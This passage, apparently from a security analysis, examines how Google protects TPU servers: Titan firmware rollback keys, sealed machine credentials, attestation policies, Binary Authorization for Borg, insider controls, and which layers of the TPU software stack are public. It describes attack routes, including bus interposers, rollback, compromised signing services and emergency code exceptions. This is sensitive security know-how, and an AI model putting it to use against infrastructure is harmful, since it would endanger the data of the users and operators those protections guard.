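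Google does not explain how the hardware does this, but a chain of one-way hashes would be a simple method. Each key would be the hash of the next one up:

key 6 = hash(key 7), and key 5 = hash(key 6).

The hardware would give key 7 to firmware 7, which could hash it once to get key 6. Firmware 6 would get only key 6 and could not reverse the hash to find key 7.

Google then issues new machine credentials, the private key and certificate with which a machine proves to other machines that it belongs to the fleet. It encrypts each machine's new credential so that Titan can unlock it only with key 7. The chips can now do the following:

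| Titan firmware | Old credential, bound to version 6 | New credential, bound to version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Can decrypt | Cannot decrypt |
| 7 | Can decrypt | Can decrypt |

If an attacker puts firmware 6 back on a machine, the chip can no longer derive key 7, so the new credential on the disk is useless. The attacker can't get a fresh credential either, because Titan's signatures include its firmware version and Google's systems would detect that the request came from a chip running firmware 6.

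However, the top left cell of the table is a problem because the rolled-back chip can still decrypt the old credential, and other machines would accept that credential if it were still valid. Google therefore also has to revoke the old credentials so that other machines refuse them. Deleting them from every disk would not be enough, because the attacker may have copied one before the patch, or even used the flaw to extract the private key, which would work without any Titan chip.

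Firmware 7 needs access to key 6 because a machine that has just updated may still have data that it encrypted under the old version, and it would lose that data without the old key.

This design lets Google recover from a flaw in almost any part of Titan's code. Google can't repair the boot ROM or the hardware that derives the keys, because both are permanent. McLellan writes that the boot ROM therefore has to be small and free of bugs. Outsiders can't check whether it is, because Google has not published the design of its production Titan chips.

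### Tampering on the bus

Titan is a separate chip, so it communicates with the processor over wires on the circuit board. Someone with access to the board can put a small device called an interposer on those wires and change the signals between the two chips. Google Cloud acknowledges that an attacker can bypass an external root of trust this way.

The interposer might let Titan read and approve the genuine firmware, then send the processor something else. Or it might discard the measurement of a malicious kernel and send Titan the measurement of a normal one. Google says its threat model also includes attackers who intercept the machine's credential on the bus after Titan has decrypted it.

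These attacks can compromise a TPM on a modern server with less than $30 of equipment, according to OSFC's *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, the summary of a talk at a firmware conference. It adds that the attacks are getting easier as servers become more modular, presumably because the wires then run between separate boards. The summary does not report an attack on Titan, but Titan uses the same kind of bus.

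An attacker usually needs physical access to the machine, so the most likely attacker is a technician or someone in the supply chain. However, Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from an industry standards body, notes that some boards already have a programmable chip on these wires for ordinary engineering reasons, and that an attacker who took over that chip remotely might not need physical access.

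The draft's remedy is to put a small root of trust inside the processor's package, where an interposer on the board can't reach it. This internal root of trust measures the earliest firmware and derives a key from those measurements. The firmware uses that key to set up a protected session with the external chip. If an attacker has substituted different firmware, the key is different, and a remote verifier can detect the change.

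A more cunning attacker could send the true measurements to a fake security chip and false ones to the real chip. To prevent this, the firmware also records the external chip's public key in the internal root of trust, so the verifier can tell which chip received the true measurements. This does not protect against attackers who open the processor's package or find new bugs in approved firmware.

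### Caliptra, and whether a TPU has it

Google's version of this remedy uses Caliptra, a root of trust that chip designers build into a larger chip. In 2022, Google announced that it was joining AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia in contributing Caliptra to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from the group that hosts the project, describes the hardware design and firmware as open source and says outside reviewers have audited both. The four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so Google can't control the design alone, unlike Titan's.

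Within Titanium, Caliptra measures the code and configuration of the chip that contains it and signs the result with a key that never leaves the hardware. It also measures the chip's debug settings. Google Cloud describes the debugging features as giving the highest conceivable level of access to data in a server, so it matters whether they are left on. Titan still protects the boot flash and handles revocation and recovery for the whole machine.

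The chip around an open Caliptra block can still be closed. In the basic version, the larger chip may have its own root of trust, which starts at the same time and sends its measurements to Caliptra. Caliptra then signs measurements from a component that may be closed. The company that builds the chip also supplies some of the parts Caliptra depends on, including its fuses and its source of random noise.

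Caliptra is not documented in any specific TPU generation. Google said in 2024 that its future TPUs and Arm-based chips would include Caliptra, but it did not name a generation. Google Cloud's paper on Titanium mentions TPUs only in general terms.

The closest evidence comes from *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), Google's conference slides on the Ironwood chip, which list an "integrated root-of-trust (iROT) controller" with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. The slides do not mention Caliptra. The Trusted Computing Group uses almost the same abbreviation for any root of trust inside a chip's package, so the controller could be Caliptra or Google's own design.

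Ironwood also supports two PCIe features, Data Object Exchange and Component Measurement and Authentication, which let a host ask a device to prove its identity and report its firmware measurements. So an Ironwood TPU has the hardware to take part in attestation. The slides present this as support for confidential computing, which they describe as a key requirement for Google and its cloud customers. They don't show which customers, if any, can see the attestation results.

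One diagram in the slides also shows a PCIe link to Google's management controller, separate from the host's much faster link. If that controller can reach the TPU without going through the host, the controller's firmware affects the TPU's security as well as the host's.

Less is known about the eighth generation's training and inference chips. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers their memory, networks and cooling but does not mention a root of trust. It reports that servers with the inference chip, TPU 8i, use Google's Arm-based Axion CPU instead of the x86 processors in earlier servers. These hosts may gain Caliptra if Google has kept to its 2024 plan for Arm chips. But they lose the separate boot check that an Intel or AMD processor could provide, and with it the safeguard that an attacker would need insiders at two companies.

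Caliptra might eventually help customers check machines themselves. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification that would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. Engineers from Google and AMD are due to present it in October. The device would tie each new key to its existing identity and its measured software. A tenant could later recognise a particular device by the certificate the tenant had installed, but would still need some reason to trust the device when first enrolling it.

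### From the first Titan to OpenTitan

Google began shipping devices with off-the-shelf roots of trust in 2009. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that the company had little or no access to these chips' source code and had decided by 2014 to design its own chips. Its engineers designed the earliest Titan chips that year, and Google presented Titan publicly in 2017.

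At the 2018 conference, Google said it also wanted an open version of Titan. McLellan reports that Titan was proprietary, but that Google thought its basic security mechanisms were common enough to share. Google started the open version, OpenTitan, in 2018 with commercial, academic and non-profit partners. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, hosts the project. Nuvoton, a chip manufacturer, began making the production version in early 2025.

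In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public. Google was then preparing it for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later that year. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute that has tested the chip's hardware, likewise says in *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* that the chip is in use in Chromebooks and will "soon" be in data centres. Most Titan chips in Google's servers are therefore probably still the older, closed kind.

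The text of Google Cloud's paper on Titanium dates from September 2024 and lists OpenTitan as a project that Google uses in Titan chips, but Nuvoton had not yet begun making production OpenTitan chips. Most likely, either some Titan chips share parts of OpenTitan's design or the paper was referring to the upcoming chip.

OpenTitan also gives a buyer more control than earlier designs did. The buyer can take control of the chip through ownership transfer and update its firmware without waiting for another company to co-sign. In a Google data centre, though, Google owns the chip, so a customer who rents the server doesn't get this control.

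### Which parts are open

The OpenTitan partners publish the hardware design at the level of registers and logic, the code that tests it, guidelines for putting the chip into a product, and reference firmware. These do not cover everything in a finished chip. McLellan explains that the flash and fuses depend on the factory that makes the chip, and that the random number generator needs analogue circuits as well as digital logic. The factory may keep its designs for these parts secret.

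| Part | OpenTitan | Older production Titan |
|---|---|---|
| Digital logic | Open | Closed |
| Tests of the design | Open | Closed |
| Firmware | Reference version open | Closed |
| Flash, fuses and analogue circuits | May be closed, depending on the factory | Closed |
| Connection to the board | Guidelines open | Closed, except for an early published server design |

The exception in the last row is Zaius, a server based on IBM's POWER9 processor. Its complete schematics are public and, according to McCune and Altherr, show how Titan checks the management controller's firmware. Outsiders can therefore study where Titan sat in one early machine, but not the code that ran inside it.

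The reference firmware may also differ from the firmware Google will run in its own data centres. It gives companies something to build on, and Google's two announcements don't promise to publish the exact firmware for those data centres. Without that firmware, an outsider could study the chip's hardware but not the program that controls what a TPU server may start.

In early 2025, OpenTitan's public code came to more than 1.5 million lines, about a third of them hardware description. The trusted base is smaller, because this total includes tests and other code that never goes into a chip. Anyone can exclude that code and count the rest, which nobody outside Google can do for the older Titan.

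People outside the project can also test the chip against its published design. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that its tests of engineering and production chips led to several improvements in the chips' defences. The institute worked with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, so it was not fully independent of the designers. Because the design is open, others can still repeat and extend the work without asking Google first.

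## How Google decides which machines may run jobs

Titan can stop a machine from starting firmware that Google has not signed. But a machine can still start software that Google once signed but no longer trusts, or contain a network card whose firmware the main Titan chip never examines. Google therefore also limits what a machine can do after it starts. The machine can't communicate with the rest of the fleet unless it has started the intended software, and it gets no jobs until its security chips have reported their measurements.

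### The sealed machine credential

Before two machines in Google's fleet exchange traffic, each checks that Google's internal certificate authority, a service that vouches for public keys, has certified the other's key. According to Google, a machine passes this check with the key and certificate in its machine credential.

The machine uses this credential in ALTS, a protocol that encrypts calls between Google's services and proves who is at each end. Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) put this traffic at around ten billion calls a second. Each job also has its own credential, which Borg, the system that assigns jobs, sends to the machine over an ALTS connection. A machine that can't prove its identity therefore can't receive a job or the keys the job would need to fetch users' data.

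Someone who copied a machine credential from a disk could pose as that machine. To prevent this, Google seals the credential. It encrypts the private key so that only the machine's own Titan chip can decrypt it, and only if the machine has started approved software. Google repeats the process when it updates the machine:

1. Google's automation starts the update and tells the credential service which software versions the machine should run.
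2. The credential service asks Titan for a sealing key that the chip will use only if the machine starts those versions.
3. The service compares the policy attached to the key with the versions it expects. If they match, it issues a new certified credential.
4. The service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
5. The machine stores the encrypted credential on its disk, and Titan decrypts it the next time the machine starts.

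The comparison in step 3 matters because an intruder may already be on the machine and might otherwise get Google to encrypt the new credential with a key that works under any kernel.

If an attacker replaces the kernel before the next boot, the encrypted credential is still on the disk, but Titan will not decrypt it because the new kernel's measurement does not match the policy. The machine gets no work until Google's automation repairs it.

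This also means that a machine that can use its credential must have started approved software. An ordinary connection shows this to other machines without giving them any measurements, which is why Google calls it "implicit attestation".

An intruder who breaks into the kernel after Titan unlocks the credential can still use it. Google Cloud says that each credential works only with the local Titan chip, even if an attacker has full control of the machine. That should be true of the encrypted copy, but Google's concern about interception between Titan and the CPU suggests that the private key leaves the chip. If so, an intruder in the kernel could copy the key and use it elsewhere until Google revoked it.

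In 2017, many of the certificates for Google's production machines had no expiry date, because Google feared that badly synchronised clocks would cause outages. It replaced these certificates every few months, and revoked them by sending a list to every machine that used ALTS. Each machine checked its copy before accepting a connection. Revocation works well for a theft that Google knows about, but an undetected thief might have been able to use the stolen credentials for months.

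### Checking a machine with several roots of trust

Google's account of sealing covers the software that starts on the main CPU. Other processors in a server start their own firmware, and Google Cloud describes machines in which one root of trust measures the CPU's software and another measures the network card's. To check these parts together, a verifier on another machine requests the measurements from each root of trust and compares them with a policy.

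Google writes a separate policy for each machine. It contains the following details for every root of trust:

| Entry in the policy | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Root certificate | Lets the verifier confirm that a genuine chip signed the answer |
| Unique hardware identity | Exposes an answer from a different chip |
| Firmware identity | Gives the firmware version that the root of trust itself should run |
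| Expected measurements for each stage of the boot | Lets the verifier detect the wrong software |
| Name of the root of trust | Distinguishes it from the others in the machine |
| Physical location | Helps Google's repair systems find the part |

Google builds each machine's policy from two sets of records. When technicians build or repair a machine, Google creates a model of its hardware that lists the roots of trust it should contain. Google's management system also records what software the machine should have and which root of trust should measure that software. The system combines the two records into a policy, signs it and gives it a unique revocation number. It makes a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes.

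Google then stores the policy on the machine it describes. The machine can't alter the policy without invalidating its signature. Google stores the policy there for reliability. If the verifier had to fetch policies from a central database, a fault in that database could stop Google from scheduling any jobs. The verifier also keeps its own copies of the public keys and the revocation list, so it doesn't need to contact another service during the check.

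A compromised machine could still present a genuine policy from last month. The revocation list defends against this, because Google cancels the old policy's number when it issues a new one. But Google sends the list separately from the policies, so a verifier with an outdated list might briefly accept an old policy. Google says it can send updates very quickly in an emergency.

Once the verifier has accepted the policy, it challenges each root of trust. It checks that the right chip signed each answer, that the chip runs the right firmware, that the answer contains the random number from this challenge, and that the measurements match. If every check passes, Google gives the machine short-lived credentials for the job, along with any user data it needs.

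The verifier does this just before Google schedules work on a machine and at other times that Google does not list. It is therefore unclear how often Google rechecks a machine that runs one job for weeks, as a TPU host may when training a large model.

### An illustration: one outdated part in a TPU host

Google's published example has only a CPU and a network card. The illustration below adds a TPU and uses made-up version numbers. It assumes the TPU has its own root of trust that responds to Google's verifier.

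Suppose Google has found a flaw in version 11 of its network card firmware and released version 12. On one TPU host the update failed, but Google has already signed a policy that expects version 12. When the verifier challenges the machine, it gets these answers:

| Part | Policy expects | Machine reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Boot firmware 31, kernel 58 | Boot firmware 31, kernel 58 | Match |
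| Network card | Firmware 12 | Firmware 11 | Mismatch |
| TPU | Firmware 7 | Firmware 7 | Match |

All three signatures are valid and two of the three parts are up to date, but Google gives the machine no jobs. This is sensible, because every prompt would pass through the flawed card. The sealed credential alone might not have caught the problem, because Titan would still unlock it if the credential's policy covers only the CPU's software.

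Suppose an attacker deliberately kept version 11 on the card. They could put last week's policy back on the disk, but its number is on the revocation list. They could replay an answer recorded from an updated card, but it would contain the wrong random number. Or they could forward the challenge to an updated card in another server, but that card has a different hardware identity. They would need something harder to obtain, such as the signing key inside the card's root of trust.

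A simpler weakness is that the verifier checks only the parts listed in the policy. If the policy did not include the TPU, the machine would pass no matter what firmware the TPU was running. Google (2024) says in a paper on physical security that it uses device attestation "where supported by the hardware", so some parts may not support it.

The evidence is better for the host. Google says it uses Titan to attest Private AI Compute machines from the first replaceable code up to the operating system. It issues credentials to the service's programs only if the result matches Google's internal reference values. That range describes a host's boot process and doesn't establish whether the reference values include an entry for the TPU's own firmware.

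### When a machine fails

If a machine fails attestation, Google stops using it for customers' jobs until it passes and alerts its repair system, which automatically tries to reinstall the software. This might be enough to install version 12 on the host in the illustration. If it isn't, Google can return to the previous release or send out a corrected one.

Most failures come from faulty software rollouts rather than attacks. Google doesn't give numbers, but this seems very plausible for a fleet that changes so often. It also means a real attack is harder to recognise, because it produces the same kind of alert as a failed update. Automatic reinstallation may remove the attacker's software within minutes, but it may also destroy evidence of how they got in. Google Cloud's paper on Titanium says that a rejected machine triggers "investigation or repair as necessary", but doesn't explain how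 Google chooses between them.

### What may run after the machine starts

A machine whose boot record shows no problems could still run a program that copies every prompt to a file. Google's main defence against this is Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks a program before Borg starts it. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Google launches more than four billion containers a week, each a program packaged with the files it needs. People could not check every launch, so Google requires people to review the code beforehand and uses software to confirm that they did.

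Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2024) describes the process. Suppose an engineer wants to change the program that passes prompts to a TPU. At least one other engineer and the program's owners have to approve the change. An isolated build system, which the engineer can't log in to or alter, then compiles the code and signs a record of the source code, the other software that went into the program, the build settings and a hash of the result. Google calls this a verifiable build because anyone with access to the record can trace the program back to its source. If someone swaps the program afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the record.

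The team that runs the service also has to write a policy for it, and changes to that policy need review too. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- Google must be able to trace the program to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code must come from a specified place in Google's main repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
- The job's settings must go through the same review as the code. A single setting might, for example, turn on the logging of prompts.

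When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the job's policy before issuing its credentials, even if the person has permission to run the service. Google also checks running jobs at least once a day, in case their policies have changed. If a job no longer complies, Google says it notifies the team responsible, but does not say that it stops the job.

#### The exceptions

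The emergency procedure is probably the most useful exception for a dishonest engineer. During an outage, an engineer can set a flag that lets unreviewed code run, but must give a reason. Google keeps a copy of the code and notifies both its central security team and the team that owns the service. The engineer may also need a colleague's approval to access the service. But a program can copy a lot of data before anyone reads a notification, so this control may be better at identifying the culprit than at preventing the theft.

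Some services can opt out of the check at launch if they have a good enough reason. Services without access to sensitive data can have weaker policies or none.

The most important exception for TPUs is for machine learning. Google says that human review before launch does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", presumably because researchers change their code too often. It uses "alternative controls" instead, but doesn't name them. A finished service that answers users' prompts can still go through the normal process, but researchers may handle the model's weights long before then, during development. Outsiders can't judge how well the alternative controls protect those weights.

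Code from outside Google is another gap. When Google imports a change to open-source software, it checks that the change is appropriate, but it often can't require outside developers to review every change as its own engineers would. If a change were malicious, the build record would correctly show where it came from, but the program would still run.

### Google as its own verifier

Lees and Chuvakin argue that Binary Authorization prevents one failure from becoming a catastrophe. If an attacker takes over the tool that scans programs for vulnerabilities, a program may still need approval from the build system and the testers. The argument holds as long as the attacker can't change the policy that requires those approvals. Google writes both that policy and the policies for its machines, and runs the systems that enforce them.

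Mistakes that make these policies too strict are much easier to find than mistakes that make them too lax, even though the lax ones are worse for users' data. If Google's records list a required firmware version that doesn't exist, healthy machines fail attestation and engineers soon notice. But if someone leaves a network card out of the hardware model, every machine affected by the omission passes, and nothing draws attention to it.

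A deliberate takeover could do more. Google does not publish an analysis of this, but its design implies roughly the following:

| What the attacker controls | What they could do | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The key that signs machine policies | Make the verifier accept outdated software | Software that Google has signed and Titan has not blocked |
| The service that signs certificates | Create credentials for any machine, service or employee | A connection to the machines they want to deceive |
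| The revocation list | Revive an old policy or credential, or cut off healthy machines | A copy of the old policy or credential, if they want to revive it |
| Binary Authorization | Run a program that nobody has reviewed | A service with access to the data they want |

The certificate-signing service looks like the most dangerous of these to lose control of, so Google has split up the power to issue certificates. One system requests a certificate and another signs it, recording who made the request. Every production machine has a list of who may issue which kinds of certificate. Google's 2017 paper gives the example of Mallory, an employee who obtains a signed certificate for the network administrator's identity. When she tries to use it on another machine, that machine rejects it because she was the issuer.

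This stops Mallory, but not someone who controlled the signing service, because they could record a false issuer. All of Google's machines have that service's public keys built into their software as the starting point for trust, so Google would have to update them all to recover.

#### The controls on the people who run it

Google says nobody can take over these systems alone. Google Cloud classifies identity and access services as foundational, its most sensitive class. Apart from the lockout exception described earlier, an employee needs someone else's approval to get into one, even in an emergency. A security team reviews every case in which Google grants access. Borg's control service runs only on dedicated machines, according to Google (2024).

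To protect its most important keys, Google keeps some root keys offline in security modules and safes, and holds others only in the memory of a group of servers that must agree before acting. For everyday commands, Google gives the example of an administrator who can run Borg's command-line tool only after a member of a separate group of lead administrators approves.

Google also protects the machines against physical tampering. If sensors detect that someone has opened a locked rack and then a server inside it, Google's systems can wipe sensitive data, cut the rack off from the network and move its jobs elsewhere.

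*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers in a Google book on secure systems, points out that group approval is weakened because the approvers all use the same kind of centrally managed workstation. An attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several, then make a request from one person's computer and approve it from another's. For very risky actions, the chapter recommends that the requester also confirm the request on a separate, hardened phone. This protects against compromised workstations but not against dishonest employees, who would confirm their own requests, so Google needs a second person as well.

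That second person also has to feel able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may approve a suspicious request because it comes from a manager or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards and having independent people audit some of the approvals. It would be useful to know how often Google's approvers refuse a request.

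The paper also casts doubt on recordings of emergency sessions. A determined insider who knows the systems can evade many recording tools, and even a complete transcript may be hard to review. Google relies on such transcripts when one employee uses the lockout exception, which makes the exception riskier than it first appears.

These controls should stop most attacks that depend on one person. NCC Group, which audited Private AI Compute for Google, thought that no single insider could expose users' data, but that Google as a whole could do so by having its central controller authorise a modified server. It thought this power was unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract the data. It did not know of any commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt.

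Even if that is true of the power itself, Google could make its use easier to detect. At present, even the format of the evidence is private. Chris Fenner and Jeff Andersen, two Google engineers, explain in a post for the Trusted Computing Group that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's attestation features, through proprietary interfaces. This also makes it difficult for Google to bring in off-the-shelf hardware. They propose adding similar features to the TPM standard so that data-centre operators could use roots of trust from many vendors.

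Open interfaces would let outsiders understand what a machine reports, but someone outside Google would still have to examine the software behind the approved measurements. The obvious option is to pay an auditor, but Barrett and colleagues note that a private auditor may want the company to hire them again.

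## What is public about TPU host software and firmware

An auditor Google hires may get to read Google's source code. Everyone else has to rely on what Google publishes, which for TPU software varies widely from layer to layer. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes the chips as "co-designed with open software" and lists six software projects, all now open source. It does not mention libtpu, the closed library through which all six reach the chip.

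The table starts with the code closest to the model and works down to the hardware's own controllers.

| Layer | What it does | Who makes it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model framework | Lets developers write a model in Python | Google (JAX), Meta and others (PyTorch), Google and Meta (TorchTPU) | Source |
| Compiler, first half | Simplifies and combines the model's operations | Google and the OpenXLA project | Much of the source |
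| Compiler, second half | Produces TPU instructions | Google | Binary only, inside libtpu |
| Runtime interface (PJRT) | Defines how a framework compiles and runs programs on a chip | OpenXLA project | Source |
| libtpu | Compiles programs, runs them and handles traffic between TPUs | Google | Binary only |
| Kernel driver | Gives programs access to the chip | Google up to TPU v4, Linux developers from v5 | The main calls for v4, full source from v5 |
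| Host operating system and hypervisor | Run the physical server and its virtual machines | Google, building on Linux and KVM | Source of Linux and KVM, but not of Google's own versions |
| TPU firmware | Starts and controls the chip | Google | Nothing |
| Links between TPUs | Carry data from chip to chip | Google | Descriptions of the layout, but control software only as a binary |
| Management controller | Restarts, monitors and repairs the server | Google | Nothing specific to TPU hosts |

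Titan does not check most of the code that outsiders can read. Titan and Google's machine attestation cover the firmware and the host operating system, which are near the bottom of the table. JAX and most of the other open code start later, often in a virtual machine that the customer controls. Google has therefore opened the layers where customers already had the most control and kept closed most of the layers that customers have to take on trust.

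### One program, from Python to TPU instructions

XLA, the compiler that turns a model into TPU instructions, has an open part and a closed part, and compilation passes from one to the other partway through. Toulme located that point in *From JAX to VLIW* by renting a sixth-generation TPU for less than a dollar and compiling eight lines of JAX on it. The program multiplies two small matrices, normalises the result, applies a softmax (which turns numbers into proportions that add up to one) and multiplies by a third matrix. Large language models perform steps like these repeatedly.

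Toulme switched on options that make the compiler write its intermediate results to text files. They show the program passing through these forms:

| Form of the program | What the files show | Code that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| First list of operations (called HLO) | About 25 operations on whole matrices | Open |
| Optimised HLO | 5 combined operations, after 71 optimisation passes | Partly open |
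| Hardware-level operations (called LLO) | Steps for particular units of the chip, which go through 78 more passes | Closed |
| Final instructions | 250 bundles, plus 174 in a program that coordinates them | Closed |

A bundle is a group of instructions that the chip executes at the same time. One of Toulme's bundles starts a memory transfer, loads three blocks of data and performs three other operations.

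An outsider can trace at least one calculation from the first list of operations to the final instructions. The normalisation includes an average over 64 numbers, so the first list contains a division by 64. Because division is slow on most hardware, an early pass replaces it with a multiplication by 0.015625, which is 1/64. The source file for this pass is public and nearly 10,000 lines long. The same constant appears in the final instructions.

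The normalisation also needs a square root, and the closed half of the compiler determines how to calculate it. The open half passes on an operation called "sqrt". The final instructions compute one divided by the square root, multiply that by the original number, and correct the answer for zero and infinity, where the shortcut fails. An outsider can work out what these instructions are for, but can't read the code that selected them. This piece of the program has only ten bundles, and checking a full-sized model by hand in this way would be impractical.

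The files also show details that the JAX code doesn't. The chip multiplies in a 16-bit format even though the program supplies 32-bit numbers. It also starts copying the last matrix into fast on-chip memory during the normalisation and softmax, so that the data is ready in time.

Developers who want more control can write low-level code in a language called Pallas and decide how data moves through the chip's memory. According to Gupta and Krishnan, another piece of compiler software, Mosaic, translates Pallas code into TPU machine code, so developers still don't write the final instructions.

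The files from the closed half have a serious weakness as evidence because libtpu writes them itself. A tampered library could write harmless instructions to the file and send different ones to the chip. The vboot design openly assumes an honest compiler, and TPU users have to make the same assumption. To test it, an outsider would have to capture and decode what reaches the chip, and Google does not document the internal formats. Toulme's method is good for learning how the compiler normally behaves, but it would not catch a compiler built to falsify the files.

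### The closed library

A framework such as JAX calls libtpu through PJRT, a published interface for compiling a program, moving data to a device and running the program there. The TPU code that implements these functions is closed source.

According to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, *libtpu* handles compilation, communication between chips, and execution. Version 0.0.52 consists of seven files of 137.1 megabytes each, one for each supported variant of Python, and does not include a source package.

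PyPI publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, so two customers can confirm that they have the same one. It can also display a provenance record, which shows how a file was built or published. Google requires a record of this kind by default for the programs in its own data centres, but has not supplied one on PyPI for libtpu, the library that handles customers' models. Google could presumably publish a signed record of the build without releasing the source, which would at least make it harder to distribute a tampered version to customers undetected.

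Whether libtpu belongs in the trusted base depends on who the attacker is. On a rented TPU, libtpu runs inside the customer's virtual machine. A hostile customer could modify it or write a replacement, so Google can't rely on it to protect anyone else.

For a customer who wants to keep model weights secret, libtpu is part of the trusted base because it handles the weights in readable form. A malicious library would still have to get the weights out of the virtual machine, and the customer can restrict which addresses the machine may contact. This protection is only partial, because libtpu also manages communication over the links between TPUs, which an ordinary network firewall doesn't cover.

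### What the opening to PyTorch users changes

Many AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that began at Meta. Google's first PyTorch software for TPUs, in 2020, required developers to change their source code and took a long time to compile. On October 20, 2026, Google and Meta released an open-source replacement, TorchTPU. Simpson (2026) writes in *Introducing TorchTPU* that a model should run on a TPU after a developer changes "cuda", which refers to Nvidia's chips, to "tpu". The team tested this on the 5,000 most downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

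There is clearly demand for TorchTPU. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* that Meta already uses it for language models, advertising and recommendations. Google also announced TPU support in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving models to users.

TorchTPU has not changed which code is open and which is closed. It translates PyTorch operations into StableHLO, a standard format that XLA accepts, and the program then follows much the same route as a JAX program. In *TorchTPU*, Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain that Google chose XLA over PyTorch's usual compiler because XLA has a long record on TPUs and can overlap calculation with communication between chips. Ibarra and colleagues point out that "native" PyTorch support therefore has a limited meaning, since XLA and specialised TPU code still do the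 low-level work. The libtpu release notes also show this dependence, as Google dropped support for Python 3.11 and then restored it to keep libtpu compatible with TorchTPU.

The release gives outsiders a new way to test the closed half. A developer can run the same PyTorch model on an Nvidia chip and a TPU and compare the answers. Small differences are normal because the chips round numbers differently, but a large one would suggest a fault in one of the two stacks. This test would not detect software that gave the right answer and also copied the prompt somewhere else.

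TorchTPU may also add a cache to the trusted base. Basile and colleagues say it stores compiled programs so that the TPU doesn't have to wait for the compiler each time. Developers can share the cache among several hosts. Anyone able to alter a shared cache might be able to choose what the other hosts run, so a customer would need to protect it as carefully as the model's source code.

### The calls that reach the driver

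The best public evidence about the layer below libtpu comes from gVisor, an open-source sandbox that Google created for untrusted programs. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel between a program and the host kernel. This second kernel receives most of the program's requests and either handles them itself or makes a more limited request to the host kernel.

A program that uses a TPU has to reach actual hardware, so gVisor's developers added a component called tpuproxy, which forwards selected requests to the real driver. A Linux program controls a device through a system call named ioctl, which takes a number specifying the command. According to gVisor's *TPU Support*, tpuproxy copies the command's parameters and makes the same call on the host with very little interference. The developers had to list every command they were willing to forward, and they published the code.

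A snapshot from July 2024 includes separate files for older and newer TPUs. For TPU v4, gVisor's *tpu_v4.go* (2023) forwards six commands, refuses seven others because nobody had implemented them yet, and rejects everything else as invalid. For TPU v5 and later, gVisor's *tpu.go* (2023) covers seven:

| | TPU v4 and earlier | TPU v5 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Gasket, from Google | VFIO, a standard part of Linux |
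| Getting access | Open the device file directly | Attach the device to a "container", then open it |
| Memory | Map a buffer so the TPU can reach it, and unmap it | Ask which regions of the device a program can map |
| Interrupts (signals from the chip) | Register one, remove one, clear the counts | Read their settings and change them |
| Other | Reset the chip | Read general information, reset the chip |

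The newer interface also has commands for the container itself, which control what host memory the device can use. gVisor handles those elsewhere, so the total is more than seven.

These commands let a program set up access to the chip, but they don't multiply matrices or load models. Much of the later work can then go through memory that the program and the TPU share, without a system call for each operation. The proxy's code therefore shows how a program connects to a TPU, but not what the program sends it afterwards. Outsiders can learn that only by reverse-engineering libtpu.

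A TPU can read and write host memory without involving the CPU, and the code also shows that gVisor does not validate the memory buffers a program supplies for this purpose. gVisor also offers little protection against a flaw in the real driver that an attacker can trigger with a permitted command. Its documentation describes both limits. gVisor still blocks many attacks on the rest of the Linux kernel, which is useful because AI programs depend on many third-party libraries.

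A hostile customer may not need to get past gVisor. On Google's Kubernetes service, gVisor separates a program from the operating system of a virtual machine that the customer already rents. A customer who rents a TPU virtual machine with full administrative rights can open the device without going through gVisor. The barriers that protect Google and other customers are the hypervisor, the hardware that limits the TPU's access to memory, and the TPU itself.

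### Moving the driver out of the kernel

Google's change from Gasket to VFIO probably did more than any other to open the lower half of the stack to the public, although Google may have made it for purely practical reasons. Gasket is Google's framework for drivers of its own chips. A version for a small TPU used in cameras and similar devices was once in an experimental area of the Linux source code, but the Linux developers removed it in 2021.

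VFIO, by contrast, is a part of Linux that gives an ordinary program direct access to a device, and it isn't written for any particular chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page explains that, before VFIO, developers had to get such a device's driver accepted into Linux, maintain it separately, or use an older framework that could not protect memory from the device. gVisor's documentation lists VFIO as the interface for TPU v5 and all later models it supports, up to Ironwood, which it calls TPU7x.

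With VFIO, less TPU-specific code has to run inside the kernel, where a single bug can expose the whole operating system. The part that stays in the kernel is public, and many other companies depend on it and have reason to examine it. This makes the trusted base smaller in a way that matters, at least for the operating system that runs the driver.

The TPU-specific logic is still needed, however, and most of it has presumably moved into libtpu. A bug there is less dangerous to the rest of the machine, because libtpu has only the privileges of the program that uses it. But outsiders can't read libtpu's code. For a customer worried about keeping a model secret, the move may therefore have replaced some closed code in the kernel with closed code in a library that handles the same data.

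VFIO also makes the IOMMU more important. This unit in the host restricts which parts of memory a device can reach. A correctly configured IOMMU prevents a program that takes full control of a TPU from using the chip to read another program's memory. If the IOMMU is misconfigured, direct access to the TPU could give a program access to everything on the host. By default, gVisor leaves the application to set up this isolation. On the physical server, Google has to set it up, and customers can't see the settings.

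### On the physical host

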